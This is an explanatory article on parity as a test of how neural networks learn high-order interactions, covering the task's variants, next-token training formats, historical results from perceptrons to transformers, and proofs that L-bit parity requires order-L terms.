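# Parity as a test of high-order interactions and generalisation in neural networks

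## What is the parity task?

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones in it is odd and 0 if it is even. Engineers use parity to detect transmission errors. The sender appends a bit that makes the total number of ones even, so a receiver who counts an odd total knows that the message changed on the way. Machine learning researchers use parity to test neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. They show a network strings together with their parities, adjust the weights until it gives the right answers, then test it on other strings.

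Parity is an appealing test because the right answer is unambiguous and yet networks that handle much messier problems often get it wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), which examines whether a model's confidence is a good guide to its correctness, uses parity for this reason and describes it as "mechanistically easy but practically hard".

The 8-bit string 10110110 has five ones, so its parity is 1. Changing any one bit makes the count four or six, so the parity becomes 0.

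If the last bit is covered instead, the other seven, 1011011, contain five ones, so the parity is 1 if the covered bit is 0, and 0 if it is 1. Someone who knows only seven bits of a random eight-bit string can guess its parity no better than chance. In most classification problems, a single missing input matters less. For example, the seven bits above are enough to tell that the string has more ones than zeros.

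### Two ways to work it out

Given a short string, a person would probably count the ones and check whether the total is odd. This always works, though the total can grow as the string gets longer.

The other procedure needs no counting. Write 0 on a slip of paper and read the string from left to right. At each 0 leave the slip alone, and at each 1 flip what it shows. After the last bit the slip shows the parity. For 10110110 it goes like this:

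| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slip afterwards | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Parity can be computed by reading the string one bit at a time and storing a single bit, however long the string is. This procedure is a finite automaton with two states. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) defines its parity benchmark this way, with state 0 for an even number of ones so far and state 1 for an odd number.

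When the string has only two bits, parity is the exclusive-or function, XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ:

| First bit | Second bit | Parity (XOR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each step XORs the running parity on the slip with the next bit. So anything that can compute XOR reliably and feed each answer into the next step can compute parity at any length.

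### Full, subset and running parity

Researchers use "parity" for three related tasks, and results for one often do not carry over to the others. Below, L is the number of bits and x₁, x₂, …, x_L are the bits.

Full parity is the sum of all L bits modulo 2, meaning the remainder after division by 2:

parity(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_L) mod 2

Subset parity is the same sum over only k of the L bits, where the learner does not know which k. Suppose the relevant positions in 10110110 are 2, 3 and 7. The bits there are 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 0, and the other five bits do not affect it. When k is small, the task is usually called sparse parity. The sum is then easy to compute, and the hard part is finding the positions. There are 56 ways to pick 3 positions out of 8, and 161,700 to pick 3 out of 100.

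In running parity, the learner must give the parity of the first t bits at every position t, so the correct answers are the bottom row of the slip table. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) uses this version and points out that changing one input bit flips every answer from that position to the end. Running parity is easier to learn than full parity in one respect, because neighbouring answers differ exactly when the current bit is 1. A learner that gets the answer at every position sees the intermediate steps of the calculation, while full parity gives it only the final result.

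In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on both sparse and full parity. The networks learned sparse parity but not full parity. A claim that a network "learned parity" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version it was trained on.

One more piece of notation helps with the mathematics. Replace each bit by a sign: 0 becomes +1 and 1 becomes −1, or in a formula sᵢ = 1 − 2xᵢ. Each one in the string now contributes a factor of −1, so full parity turns from a sum into a product:

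s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L = +1 if the number of ones is even, −1 if it is odd

For 10110110, the product of the signs has five factors of −1, so it equals −1, which stands for parity 1. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) uses this form for running parity, where the target at position t is the product of the first t signs. The sign form also shows why parity is difficult. The function is a single product of all L inputs, an interaction of order L, and cannot be written as a sum of lower-order terms.

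### Networks and training

The simplest trainable model is a linear model, which multiplies each input by its own weight and adds up the results. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the formula as y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where y is the output, b is a constant and the w's are the weights. For a yes-or-no question, the answer depends on whether y exceeds a threshold. Each input contributes to y separately, and no choice of weights lets the model compute even the XOR of two bits.

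A neural network adds layers of computing units, called hidden layers, between the input and the output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. Without these nonlinear functions, the whole network would be equivalent to a single linear model. A feed-forward network receives the entire string at once and passes values in one direction, from input to output.

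A recurrent network instead reads the string one item at a time. It carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next, and applies the same weights at every step. It could in principle run the slip procedure directly, using its state as the slip. Many experiments use a recurrent design called the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has gates that control what the state keeps and discards.

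A transformer processes all positions in its input together. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes the simplest transformer as layers of self-attention, each followed by a small feed-forward network that works on every position separately. In self-attention, each position collects a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on what those positions contain. The number of layers does not change with the input, which is important for parity because a string of a thousand bits gets no more rounds of computation in a single pass than a string of ten.

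Training usually means gradient descent. The network starts with small random weights and predicts the parities of some examples from the training set, the strings whose correct parities are available during training. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. The training program calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, changes all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because the starting weights are random, two runs can end differently, so careful experimenters report several runs.

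There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so a network could memorise the answers, and high accuracy on the training set cannot rule this out. Experimenters therefore test the network on held-out strings, which are not used in training. In *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (2025), a small network designed for analog hardware got all 52 held-out 8-bit strings right, while guessing would get about 26.

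### From perceptrons to transformers

Parity was first used in the field to find out what a learning machine could not do. The best-known learning machine of the 1960s was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the late 1950s. It runs many small tests on the input, gives each a weight, and outputs yes if the weighted total passes a threshold. A theorem guaranteed that a perceptron would eventually learn any pattern for which suitable weights existed, but hardly anyone had asked which patterns those were.

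In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) defined the order of a pattern as the smallest number k for which tests that each look at k points or fewer are enough to recognise it. They proved that the order of parity equals the size of the whole input, so at least one test has to look at every point. They were interested in parity partly for its own sake, but mostly because it illustrated their methods clearly and helped them analyse other patterns.

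Their book, *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), followed two years later. Its parity theorem limits perceptrons whose tests each depend on only part of the input. Minsky and Papert knew that a layer of hidden units removes this obstacle, but there was no good way to train the hidden units. The book is often remembered, a little unfairly, as a proof that neural networks cannot do XOR. Minsky and Papert were also scornful of guarantees that a machine will learn "eventually", since a machine that tried every possible setting of its weights would do that too. They wanted to know how much faster than blind search a machine learned.

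In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985, usually cited as a 1986 book chapter), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams tested backpropagation on parity. Backpropagation trains hidden units by passing the error backwards through the layers to work out how each weight should change. They called parity very difficult because the most similar strings, those that differ in a single bit, need different answers. They trained networks on strings of two to eight bits. In the 4-bit case they describe, the network found a solution after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen possible strings, and the number of hidden units switched on matched the number of zeros in the input. On XOR, the 2-bit case, training got stuck only twice in hundreds of runs.

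This answered the doubts about training, but the 4-bit network was trained on all sixteen possible strings, so none were left to test whether it generalised.

Thirty years later Kalchbrenner, Danihelka and Graves (2015), in *Grid Long Short-Term Memory*, did test on unseen strings. They gave the network the whole string at once, because reading one bit at a time and keeping a running result reduces the problem to 2-bit parity. Ordinary feed-forward networks solved 30-bit strings but failed at 35 bits and above. A deep network with LSTM-style memory cells running through its layers solved strings of up to 250 bits, where solving meant getting 100 random unseen strings right. It had seen at most 10 million of the roughly 10⁷⁵ possible strings, so it cannot have succeeded by memorising them.

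Since then researchers have turned their attention to input length, because language models must handle inputs of any size. They train a model on short strings and test it on longer ones. They have also adapted the task to images. *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026) draws the bits as a row of white and gray blocks with a black block at the end. A recurrent model that looks at the image piece by piece still solves the task on rows much longer than those it was trained on.

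### Four questions

"Can this network do parity?" can mean any of these:

1. Can the network represent parity? That is, does some setting of its weights give the right answer for every string of length L?
2. Does training find such a setting?
3. Does the trained network get unseen strings of the same length right?
4. Does it get longer strings right?

Whether a network can represent parity is a mathematical question, answered by finding weights that work or proving that none exist. The training data, starting weights and training method also affect whether it learns parity and generalises. A network can score perfectly on the training strings by memorising their answers, so experimenters also test it on strings held out of training. A network that is right on every 16-bit string may still fail on 17-bit strings.

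A network that computes parity correctly at one length may therefore fail at another, though success sometimes extends to much longer strings. The model in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* trained on 16-bit strings and then computed running parity without error on strings of a million bits. It took one more step for every extra bit, which a transformer's fixed number of layers does not allow.

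Failures on parity are harder to interpret. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do. Under three of them, transformers cannot express parity; under a fourth, they struggle to learn it; and under the other three, it is easy. In the experiments, parity was hard for small transformers as the strings grew from 8 to 256 bits, with up to 65,536 training strings. It was also hard for networks trained on strings of 8 to 32 bits and tested on strings of up to 256 bits, and for five large language models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

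The small transformers did not fit even their training data, which Altabaa and colleagues take as a sign that training got stuck. If so, the result does not support the theories that say transformers cannot express parity, because weights that compute it may still exist. The transformers' failure on 256-bit strings is also no evidence about generalising to longer strings, because they never learned the rule at 32 bits.

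## How is parity posed as next-token prediction?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, word fragments or single characters, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To pose parity this way, an experimenter draws a random string of L bits, computes its parity and appends it as one more token. For example, 10110110 has parity 1, so the full sequence is 101101101. The first L tokens are the context, and token L + 1, the parity, is the target.

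*Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* poses its 8-bit task like this and treats it as an elementary language model.

The network turns each bit into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and combines the embeddings into two scores, a for the token 0 and b for the token 1. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities: token 1 gets eᵇ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) and token 0 gets the rest. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token. A model that gives 0 and 1 equal probability has a loss of log 2, which is 0.693 nats or 1 bit of information. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 1 has a loss of zero.

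### Which tokens the loss covers

The simplest choice is to compute the loss on the answer token alone. The task is then ordinary yes-or-no classification, and each string gives the network one bit of feedback.

Language models do not normally train like that. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, points out that in next-token training every token is both an input for later predictions and a label for the tokens before it. A model trained on 101101101 must therefore also predict the eight random bits. The context doesn't help with these, so the best it can do is give 0 and 1 equal probability each time. Only the last of its nine predictions depends on parity.

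The same bits are all needed as context, because the answer depends on every one of them. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) separates tokens' roles as context and as prediction targets in ordinary text by replacing some tokens with random ones and others with plausible ones. Plausible replacements did less damage than random ones as prediction targets, but not as context. How well a model predicts a token is a poor guide to how much that token matters later, and parity is an extreme case of this.

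An experimenter can also train the network to output the running parity, with a loss after every bit. The input doesn't include the correct running parities, so the network has to carry the result internally.

If the text includes the running parities, the model can use them as input. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) trains its baseline language model on sequences made of the bits, a marker that ends the prompt, the running parities and the result as a word, with the loss computed only on what follows the marker. The network then needs only one XOR to compute each running parity. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* mixes sequences that contain the running parities with sequences that give only the answer, and the proportion of the two determines whether the model's most probable output is correct.

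Written steps make testing different from training. In training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier ones (teacher forcing). At test time, it reads its own earlier outputs and only the last token counts (*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, 2026). Suppose a model gets 99% of the written parities right in training, and at test time makes mistakes at the same rate, independently at each step. One mistake flips every later parity and a second flips them back, so after n steps the final answer is right with probability (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2, which is 68% for 50 steps.

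### What the average loss hides

Training programs usually report the loss averaged over all the tokens they score. For L = 8 the four formats give these totals:

| What the loss covers | Tokens scored | Total loss if the model guesses | Total loss if it has learned parity | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.693 → 0 nats |
| All bits and the answer | 9 | 9 bits | 8 bits | 0.693 → 0.616 nats |
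| Running parity after each bit | 8 | 8 bits | 0 bits | 0.693 → 0 nats |
| All bits and eight written running parities | 16 | 16 bits | 8 bits | 0.693 → 0.347 nats |

In the ordinary language-model format (the table's second row), the 8 random bits add 8 bits of loss on fresh strings, however good the model is. The parity token adds 1 bit if the model guesses and nothing if it has learned the rule, so learning the rule lowers the average loss per token only from 0.693 nats to 8/9 × 0.693, or 0.616. For a string of L bits, the possible improvement is 0.693/(L + 1), which shrinks as the string grows. At 50 bits, learning the rule lowers the average from 0.693 to 0.680, which is easy to miss on a training curve.

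A model can predict parity perfectly and still have the same average loss as one that has learned nothing. For example, a model might give the correct parity probability 1 but wrongly give every input bit a 70% chance of being 1. Its loss then averages 1.126 bits on each random input bit instead of 1, which adds up to 9.0 bits over the eight inputs. A model that has learned nothing also has a total loss of 9 bits, 1 for each input and 1 for the parity.

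A network can also reach a low training loss without learning the parity rule. If the training set holds 204 of the 256 possible strings, a network that has memorised exactly which strings are in it can predict each string with a loss of log₂ 204, or 7.67 bits, and then recall the answer with no further loss. Its average training loss is 0.591 nats, lower than the 0.616 nats of a perfect parity model on fresh strings.

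So the loss or accuracy on the answer token has to be reported separately. The same problem occurs outside parity. *Rho-1* (2024) continued training TinyLlama, a language model, on mathematical web text and tracked the loss on individual tokens. The loss fell notably for only 26% of them, stayed low throughout for 51%, and rose for 12%.

A small improvement in the average loss still matters in principle. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising the next-token loss over suitably large recurrent networks produces a model whose next few tokens no small recurrent network can reliably distinguish from the real data. A small recurrent network can check parity, so it could detect a model that still guessed the answer. However, the theorem concerns the minimum of the loss and does not show that gradient descent reaches that minimum.

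In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) dealt with a harder measurement problem, where parity is one task among others in a corpus. The corpus mixes strings made only of a's with strings that contain an odd number of b's. It has no answer token, and parity only determines where a string may end. Making parity strings rarer also changes the typical length of strings, so a poor score could come from scarcity, length or parity itself. The researchers therefore fixed the number of parity examples directly when sampling, and compared each model's predictions with the true probabilities separately for each state of the automaton that generated the strings. As the number of parity examples grew, the transformer's error in the odd state levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's.

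### Choices that change the task

Some decisions about the data look like housekeeping but alter what the network has to learn.

Whether a model needs position information depends on the version of parity. Full parity does not depend on the order of the bits. If a transformer receives no position information and every bit can attend to every other, it must give the same answer to all rearrangements of a string, so the 256 strings of 8 bits reduce to nine cases, one for each possible number of ones. Subset parity and running parity do need positions. The 8-bit model in *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* has limited position information, since it uses the same embedding for a 1 wherever it occurs but has one adjustable bias for each slot in the context. The type of position signal can also matter. *ALTA* (2024) found some generalisation to longer strings when transformers encoded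 relative positions and none when they encoded absolute ones.

The number of bits per token also matters. With one bit per token, the network must combine L tokens. If each token holds three bits, the network can memorise the parity of each of the eight possible tokens, and a 24-bit string becomes a sequence of 8 tokens. A language model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split a long run of digits unevenly. Putting spaces between the bits avoids this, provided the tokeniser then treats each bit separately.

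If all strings have the same length L, token L + 1 is always the answer. With mixed lengths, the model needs a separator to tell whether the next token is the parity or another random bit. *PAR* (2026) uses mixed lengths to obtain intermediate labels. The first j steps of a problem are themselves a shorter problem, whose answer is the intermediate result, so a model that has learned short strings can label the intermediate results of longer ones, even if the data contain only final answers.

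Parity experiments usually make each bit 1 with probability one half. Guessing gets easier if ones are rarer. With 8 bits that are each 1 with probability 0.1, the parity is even 58% of the time. A model that reads only seven of the bits and assumes the eighth is 0 will be right 90% of the time, so it can score well without using the whole string. It is best to break accuracy down by the number of ones, as *ALTA* does.

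Held-out strings should not appear in training. There are only 256 8-bit strings, so a random sample of a few hundred will contain repeats, and the experimenter must split the distinct strings before drawing examples. At 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ strings. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* draws fresh ones at every step, 12.8 million in a long run, so a test string will almost never have appeared before. Mixing lengths can make the test easier even without repeats, because the first seven bits of a held-out 8-bit string may appear in training with their parity, which leaves only one XOR to compute.

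### Training networks as classifiers

All these formats stand in for the simpler task of deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) trained networks directly on this task. They did so because theorems about what networks can compute mostly concern recognisers, machines that accept or reject a string, while experiments often claim to confirm these theorems but test something else. Their study covered 18 languages, or sets of strings, including parity, the set of strings with an odd number of ones.

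The main objective was a loss on the accept-or-reject decision at the end of the string. Some runs added a language-modelling loss, a next-symbol loss or both, computed only on strings with an odd number of ones. The language-modelling loss trains the network to predict the probability of each possible next symbol, including an end marker. The next-symbol loss trains it to predict which symbols are allowed next. For parity, 0 and 1 are always allowed, but the end marker is allowed only if the count of ones so far is odd, so its label gives the network the running parity at every position.

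The language-modelling loss gives a much weaker signal about parity. The sampling procedure assigns equal probability to every allowed action in each state of the automaton and then fixes the string's length. For parity, this makes the next bit a 1 with probability 0.4 after an even number of 1s and 0.6 after an odd number, except at the last bit. Tracking parity lowers the loss by about 0.03 bits per symbol, plus a little more because the string never ends after an even number of 1s.

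Next-symbol labels are this helpful only because the language contains strings of any length. If every string had exactly L bits, the end marker would be forbidden until the end and both bits would be allowed until the last position, so the labels would reveal nothing before then. In *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) similarly pad an automaton so that all the labels before the final step are uninformative. They conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, next-symbol labels do not make automata in general efficiently learnable.

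Butoi and colleagues trained on 10,000 strings of 0 to 40 bits, half odd and half even. They compared a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a transformer, each with five layers and about 64,000 parameters, and ran every combination ten times. The test strings had 0 to 500 bits. These are the mean accuracies on parity, for runs that used validation strings of up to 40 bits to pick the best checkpoint:

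| Objective | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject only | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| With language modelling | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| With next-symbol prediction | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| With both | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Butoi and colleagues note that language modelling lowered the LSTM's accuracy on parity, but the evidence for this is weak. The averages and their spread suggest that most recurrent runs either solved the task or stayed near chance, so the drop from 0.66 to 0.60 corresponds to about two successes in ten instead of three. Next-symbol prediction gave roughly eight successes in ten, a gain that is harder to put down to luck. The simple recurrent network had some successes with the extra objectives but none with the accept-or-reject loss alone, where its best run reached 53%. Across all 18 languages, however, no added objective helped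 consistently, and the accept-or-reject loss alone most often gave the best result.

The transformer's average scores don't show how much it improved on short strings. On unseen strings of up to 40 bits, the transformer that did best in validation scored 60% with the classification loss alone and 95% with next-symbol prediction added. On the test set that ran to 500 bits, it scored 54% and 56%. About 8% of those test strings were 40 bits or shorter, so a network that was perfect at those lengths and guessed on everything longer would score 54%.

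## Why does L-bit parity need an interaction of order L?

This table lists all eight 3-bit strings with their parities. The last column gives the parity in sign form.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Parity | s₁s₂s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

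Suppose all eight three-bit strings are equally likely and someone learns that the first bit is 0. Four strings remain, and two of them have parity 1. If they also learn that the second bit is 1, only 010 and 011 remain, with parities 1 and 0. The two parities are still equally likely, and the same is true after learning any other pair of bits.

As with the covered bit of 10110110, one unknown bit decides the parity of a string of any length, so L − 1 bits of a uniformly random string give no information about its parity. Any statistic that uses fewer than L bits, such as how often two positions agree, is therefore the same for even strings as for odd ones.

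So a network has to use every bit, but this does not show that it needs an interaction of order L. Whether a string has exactly five ones also depends on every bit, yet a weighted sum of single bits and pairs of bits is enough to decide it. To distinguish the two cases, we need a way to measure order.

### The Walsh expansion

The Walsh expansion writes a function of bits as a weighted sum of subset parities. For three bits in sign form it has eight terms, one for each subset, including the empty one:

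f(s) = c₀ + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + c₃s₃ + c₁₂s₁s₂ + c₁₃s₁s₃ + c₂₃s₂s₃ + c₁₂₃s₁s₂s₃

There are no squares because the square of +1 or −1 is always 1. Each weight is the average, over all strings, of f times the corresponding product. This works because the parities of different subsets are uncorrelated. Multiplying two of them cancels the shared bits and leaves the parity of the bits that appear in only one, which averages to zero over all strings.

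A function of L bits has 2ᴸ values, one per string, and there are 2ᴸ uncorrelated subset parities. Every function can therefore be written as a weighted sum of these parities in exactly one way, as the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove. Many papers, including *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), call this sum the Fourier expansion. The degree of the function is the size of the largest subset with a nonzero weight.

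The majority of three bits makes a useful comparison. Its expansion is

majority(s) = ½s₁ + ½s₂ + ½s₃ − ½s₁s₂s₃

For any function whose values are +1 and −1, the squared weights add up to 1, so each is a share of the total. Three-bit majority has three quarters of its share on single bits and one quarter on the triple product. Parity has only one term, s₁s₂…s_L, with weight 1. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, describe target functions by their degree and by their number of nonzero terms. Parity has the highest possible degree, L, but the fewest possible nonzero terms.

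The expansion also gives a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change its output, averaged over all strings. *The Banach-Butterfly Invariant* (2026) states that flipping bit i changes the output with probability equal to the sum of the squared weights of all terms that contain bit i. Adding these probabilities over the bits gives the average sensitivity, so it equals each term's size times its squared weight, summed over the terms. This is 3 × ¼ + 3 × ¼ = 1.5 for majority of three, and L for parity, because every flip changes the answer on every string. A function can only reach L if all its squared weight is on the order-L term, so parity and its opposite are the only yes-or-no functions that do.

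### The same function in zeros and ones

Substituting s = 1 − 2x turns the product back into a formula for bits:

parity(x) = ½ − ½(1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂)…(1 − 2x_L)

For two bits this is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. For three bits it is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃

The formula gives 3 − 6 + 4 = 1 for 111 and 2 − 2 = 0 for 110. In general, the formula includes every possible product of bits, and a product of j bits has weight (−2)ʲ⁻¹. Eight bits give 255 terms, with weights of up to 128 in absolute value. For 10110110, which has five ones, the terms add up to 5 − 20 + 40 − 40 + 16 = 1.

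Both formulas have degree L, although the two notations look very different. O'Donnell and Servedio point out in *New degree bounds for polynomial threshold functions* that the choice of notation affects the number of terms but not the degree. The substitution replaces each variable with a multiple of another variable plus a constant, which cannot raise the degree. It also works in reverse, so it cannot lower the degree either.

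### Why a linear model fails on XOR

A linear model for two bits computes b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers 1 if the total is above zero. To get XOR right it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- 00 has parity 0, so b ≤ 0.
- 10 has parity 1, so b + w₁ > 0.
- 01 has parity 1, so b + w₂ > 0.
- 11 has parity 0, so b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0.

Adding the conditions for 10 and 01 gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 0, while adding those for 00 and 11 gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no linear model computes XOR. A linear model can't compute parity on longer strings either. If one computed 8-bit parity, for example, setting six of the bits to 0 would leave a linear model that computed XOR.

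### Minsky and Papert's proof

The Walsh expansion proves that no polynomial of degree below L equals parity, but a classifier's output only needs to have the right sign. The majority of three bits, for example, has degree 3, yet the linear function s₁ + s₂ + s₃ always has the right sign. The expansion alone therefore doesn't rule out a lower-degree polynomial that has the right sign for parity.

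Minsky and Papert's notion of order allows for this, because their machine only compares a weighted total with a threshold. Complexity theorists now call this order the threshold degree, which is the lowest degree of any polynomial whose sign is right on every string. It can't exceed L, and *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC0* (2019) credits Minsky and Papert with proving that parity reaches L. The proof goes as follows.

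1. Suppose a polynomial p of degree k in the bits x₁, …, x_L is positive on every odd string and negative on every even one. A test that looks at only k bits is itself a polynomial of degree at most k in those bits, so this covers any machine built from such tests.
2. Reorder the bits in every possible way, and average the resulting copies of p. Reordering never changes the parity, so every copy has the right sign on every string, and so does the average.
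3. In the average, all products of j bits have the same weight, aⱼ. If a string has m ones, the number of products of j bits that equal 1 is the number of ways to choose j of the m ones, written C(m, j). So the average depends only on m, and equals q(m) = a₀ + a₁C(m, 1) + … + a_k C(m, k).
4. Each C(m, j) is a polynomial of degree j in m, so q has degree at most k.
5. q is negative at m = 0, positive at 1, negative at 2, and so on up to L. It changes sign L times, so it has at least L roots. A nonzero polynomial of degree k has at most k roots, so k is at least L.

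The polynomial p = 2x₁ + x₂ − 5x₁x₂ − ½ represents XOR by its sign but treats the two bits differently. It equals −½, 1½, ½ and −2½ on 00, 10, 01 and 11. Averaging p with the version that swaps the bits gives 1½(x₁ + x₂) − 5x₁x₂ − ½, which depends only on the number of ones. Its value is −½ for no ones, 1 for one and −2½ for two. A straight line cannot change from negative to positive and back to negative, but a parabola can.

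A shorter proof uses the sign form. If p has degree below L, it has no s₁s₂…s_L term, so the average of p times parity over all strings is zero. But if p always had the same sign as parity, that product would be positive on every string, and its average would be positive too.

O'Donnell and Servedio prove more generally that the order of the XOR of two functions on separate bits is the sum of their orders. A single bit has order 1, so the XOR of L bits has order L. AND does not follow this rule. Minsky and Papert found pairs of order-1 functions whose AND has an order that grows without limit as the input grows. By contrast, a counting question such as whether the input has exactly five ones has only order 2, because 9 times the number of ones, minus 2 times the number of pairs of ones, is 25 when there are five ones and at most 24 otherwise.

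| Question about a string of L bits | Order |
|---|---|
| Are there at least M ones? | 1 |
| Are there exactly M ones? | 2 |
| Does each half have more ones than zeros? | between about log L / log log L and log L |
| If the bits are squares on a grid, do the ones form one connected piece? | at least about the cube root of L |
| Is the number of ones odd? | L |

The weights can also become impractically large. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023), a commentary on the 1969 book, restates the theorem for a machine that adds up weighted products of 0/1 bits, where the total must be at least 1 for odd strings and at most 0 for even ones. After the averaging step, the weight on products of j bits must be at least 2ʲ⁻¹ in size. The exact formula for parity has weights of exactly this minimum size, and at 50 bits the largest is about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. Minsky and Papert remarked that storing all the weights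 would take more memory than storing the list of odd patterns. The large weights result from using products of 0/1 bits, though, and a machine that can multiply signs needs only a single weight of 1.

### How close lower orders can get

A model of order below L must get some strings wrong, but it can still beat chance. A linear model that answers "odd" for three ones or fewer and "even" for four or more gets 163 of the 256 8-bit strings right, or 64%, and no linear model does better. For 100 bits, the best linear model gets 54%. Higher-order models can be more accurate. For example, a polynomial of degree 4 can be right on 31 of the 32 5-bit strings. *The Expressive Power of Voting Polynomials* gives tight bounds on how well a polynomial of any given degree can do.

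This is consistent with the argument that L − 1 bits give no information about the parity. The linear model reads all L bits, and comparing the total with a threshold creates higher-order terms, as the triple product in the expansion of majority shows. But an accuracy of 60% on 8-bit strings is no evidence that a network has found part of the rule, because a linear model can do as well.

Ordinary training would not find that 64% model if it used every string equally often. The score that a polynomial of degree below L gives the correct answer averages zero over all strings. The loss is a convex function of this score, so lower loss on some strings can't make up for higher loss on others, and the average loss is lowest when the score is zero on every string and the model is only guessing.

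*Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (Peri, Febbe and Fanelli, 2026) shows this in an experiment with networks that lack the usual nonlinear functions. Each layer adds up weighted inputs and weighted products of two inputs. Multiplying two polynomials adds their degrees, so each step from one layer to the next can at most double the order. A network with an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer has two steps, so it can reach at most order 4, however many hidden units it has.

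They trained these networks on all strings of each length from 1 to 17 bits, with three runs per length. Accuracy was perfect up to the limit set by the number of layers, then dropped immediately to chance. A degree-4 polynomial could have classified 31 of the 32 five-bit strings correctly, but nothing in the loss steers training towards it. Since the networks saw every string in training, the result shows what they can represent and fit, not whether they generalise.

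### Storing XOR in an energy function

Physicists found the same limit in models of memory. An associative memory is a network of units with values +1 or −1, and an energy function that assigns a number to each configuration. The network flips one unit at a time, whenever doing so lowers the energy, so it settles in low-energy configurations. The designer tries to make these configurations the patterns to be remembered. In the standard model, the Hopfield network, the energy contains only products of two units.

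In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, Krotov and Hopfield (2016) tried to store XOR in a network of three units, with x and y for the inputs and z for the output. The memories were the four rows of the XOR table. To compute XOR, the network holds x and y fixed and sets z to the value with the lower energy. Krotov and Hopfield write false as −1 and true as +1, the reverse of the sign form above, so the stored rows are the ones where xyz = −1.

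Their energy function compares the current configuration with each memory. The overlap with a memory is the sum of the products of corresponding units, which is 3 for a perfect match. The energy is minus the sum of the overlaps, each raised to the power n. For a stored row the four overlaps are 3, −1, −1 and −1. For any other row they are −3, 1, 1 and 1. This gives:

| Power n | Energy of the four stored rows | Energy of the other four rows |
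|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −12 | −12 |
| 3 | −24 | +24 |
| 2, with negative overlaps set to 0 | −9 | −3 |

With n = 2, the standard Hopfield network, every state has the same energy, so the energy does not favour the right answer. With n = 3, the energy is 24xyz, a pure third-order interaction, and it is lowest at the stored rows.

A different pairwise energy would not help. The terms that contain z must add up to z(c + Kx + My) for some constants c, K and M. The preferred value of z therefore depends on the sign of a linear function of x and y, which cannot compute XOR.

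The last row of the table uses the power 2 and still works. Setting negative overlaps to zero puts a kink in the square, and on the four possible overlaps (−3, −1, 1 and 3) this kinked square equals a polynomial with a cubic term, which supplies the missing xyz. Krotov and Hopfield also show that updating the output units once closely approximates running an ordinary feed-forward network with one hidden layer, in which each hidden unit corresponds to one memory. The kinked square corresponds to the ReLU, a nonlinear function very common in modern networks, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.

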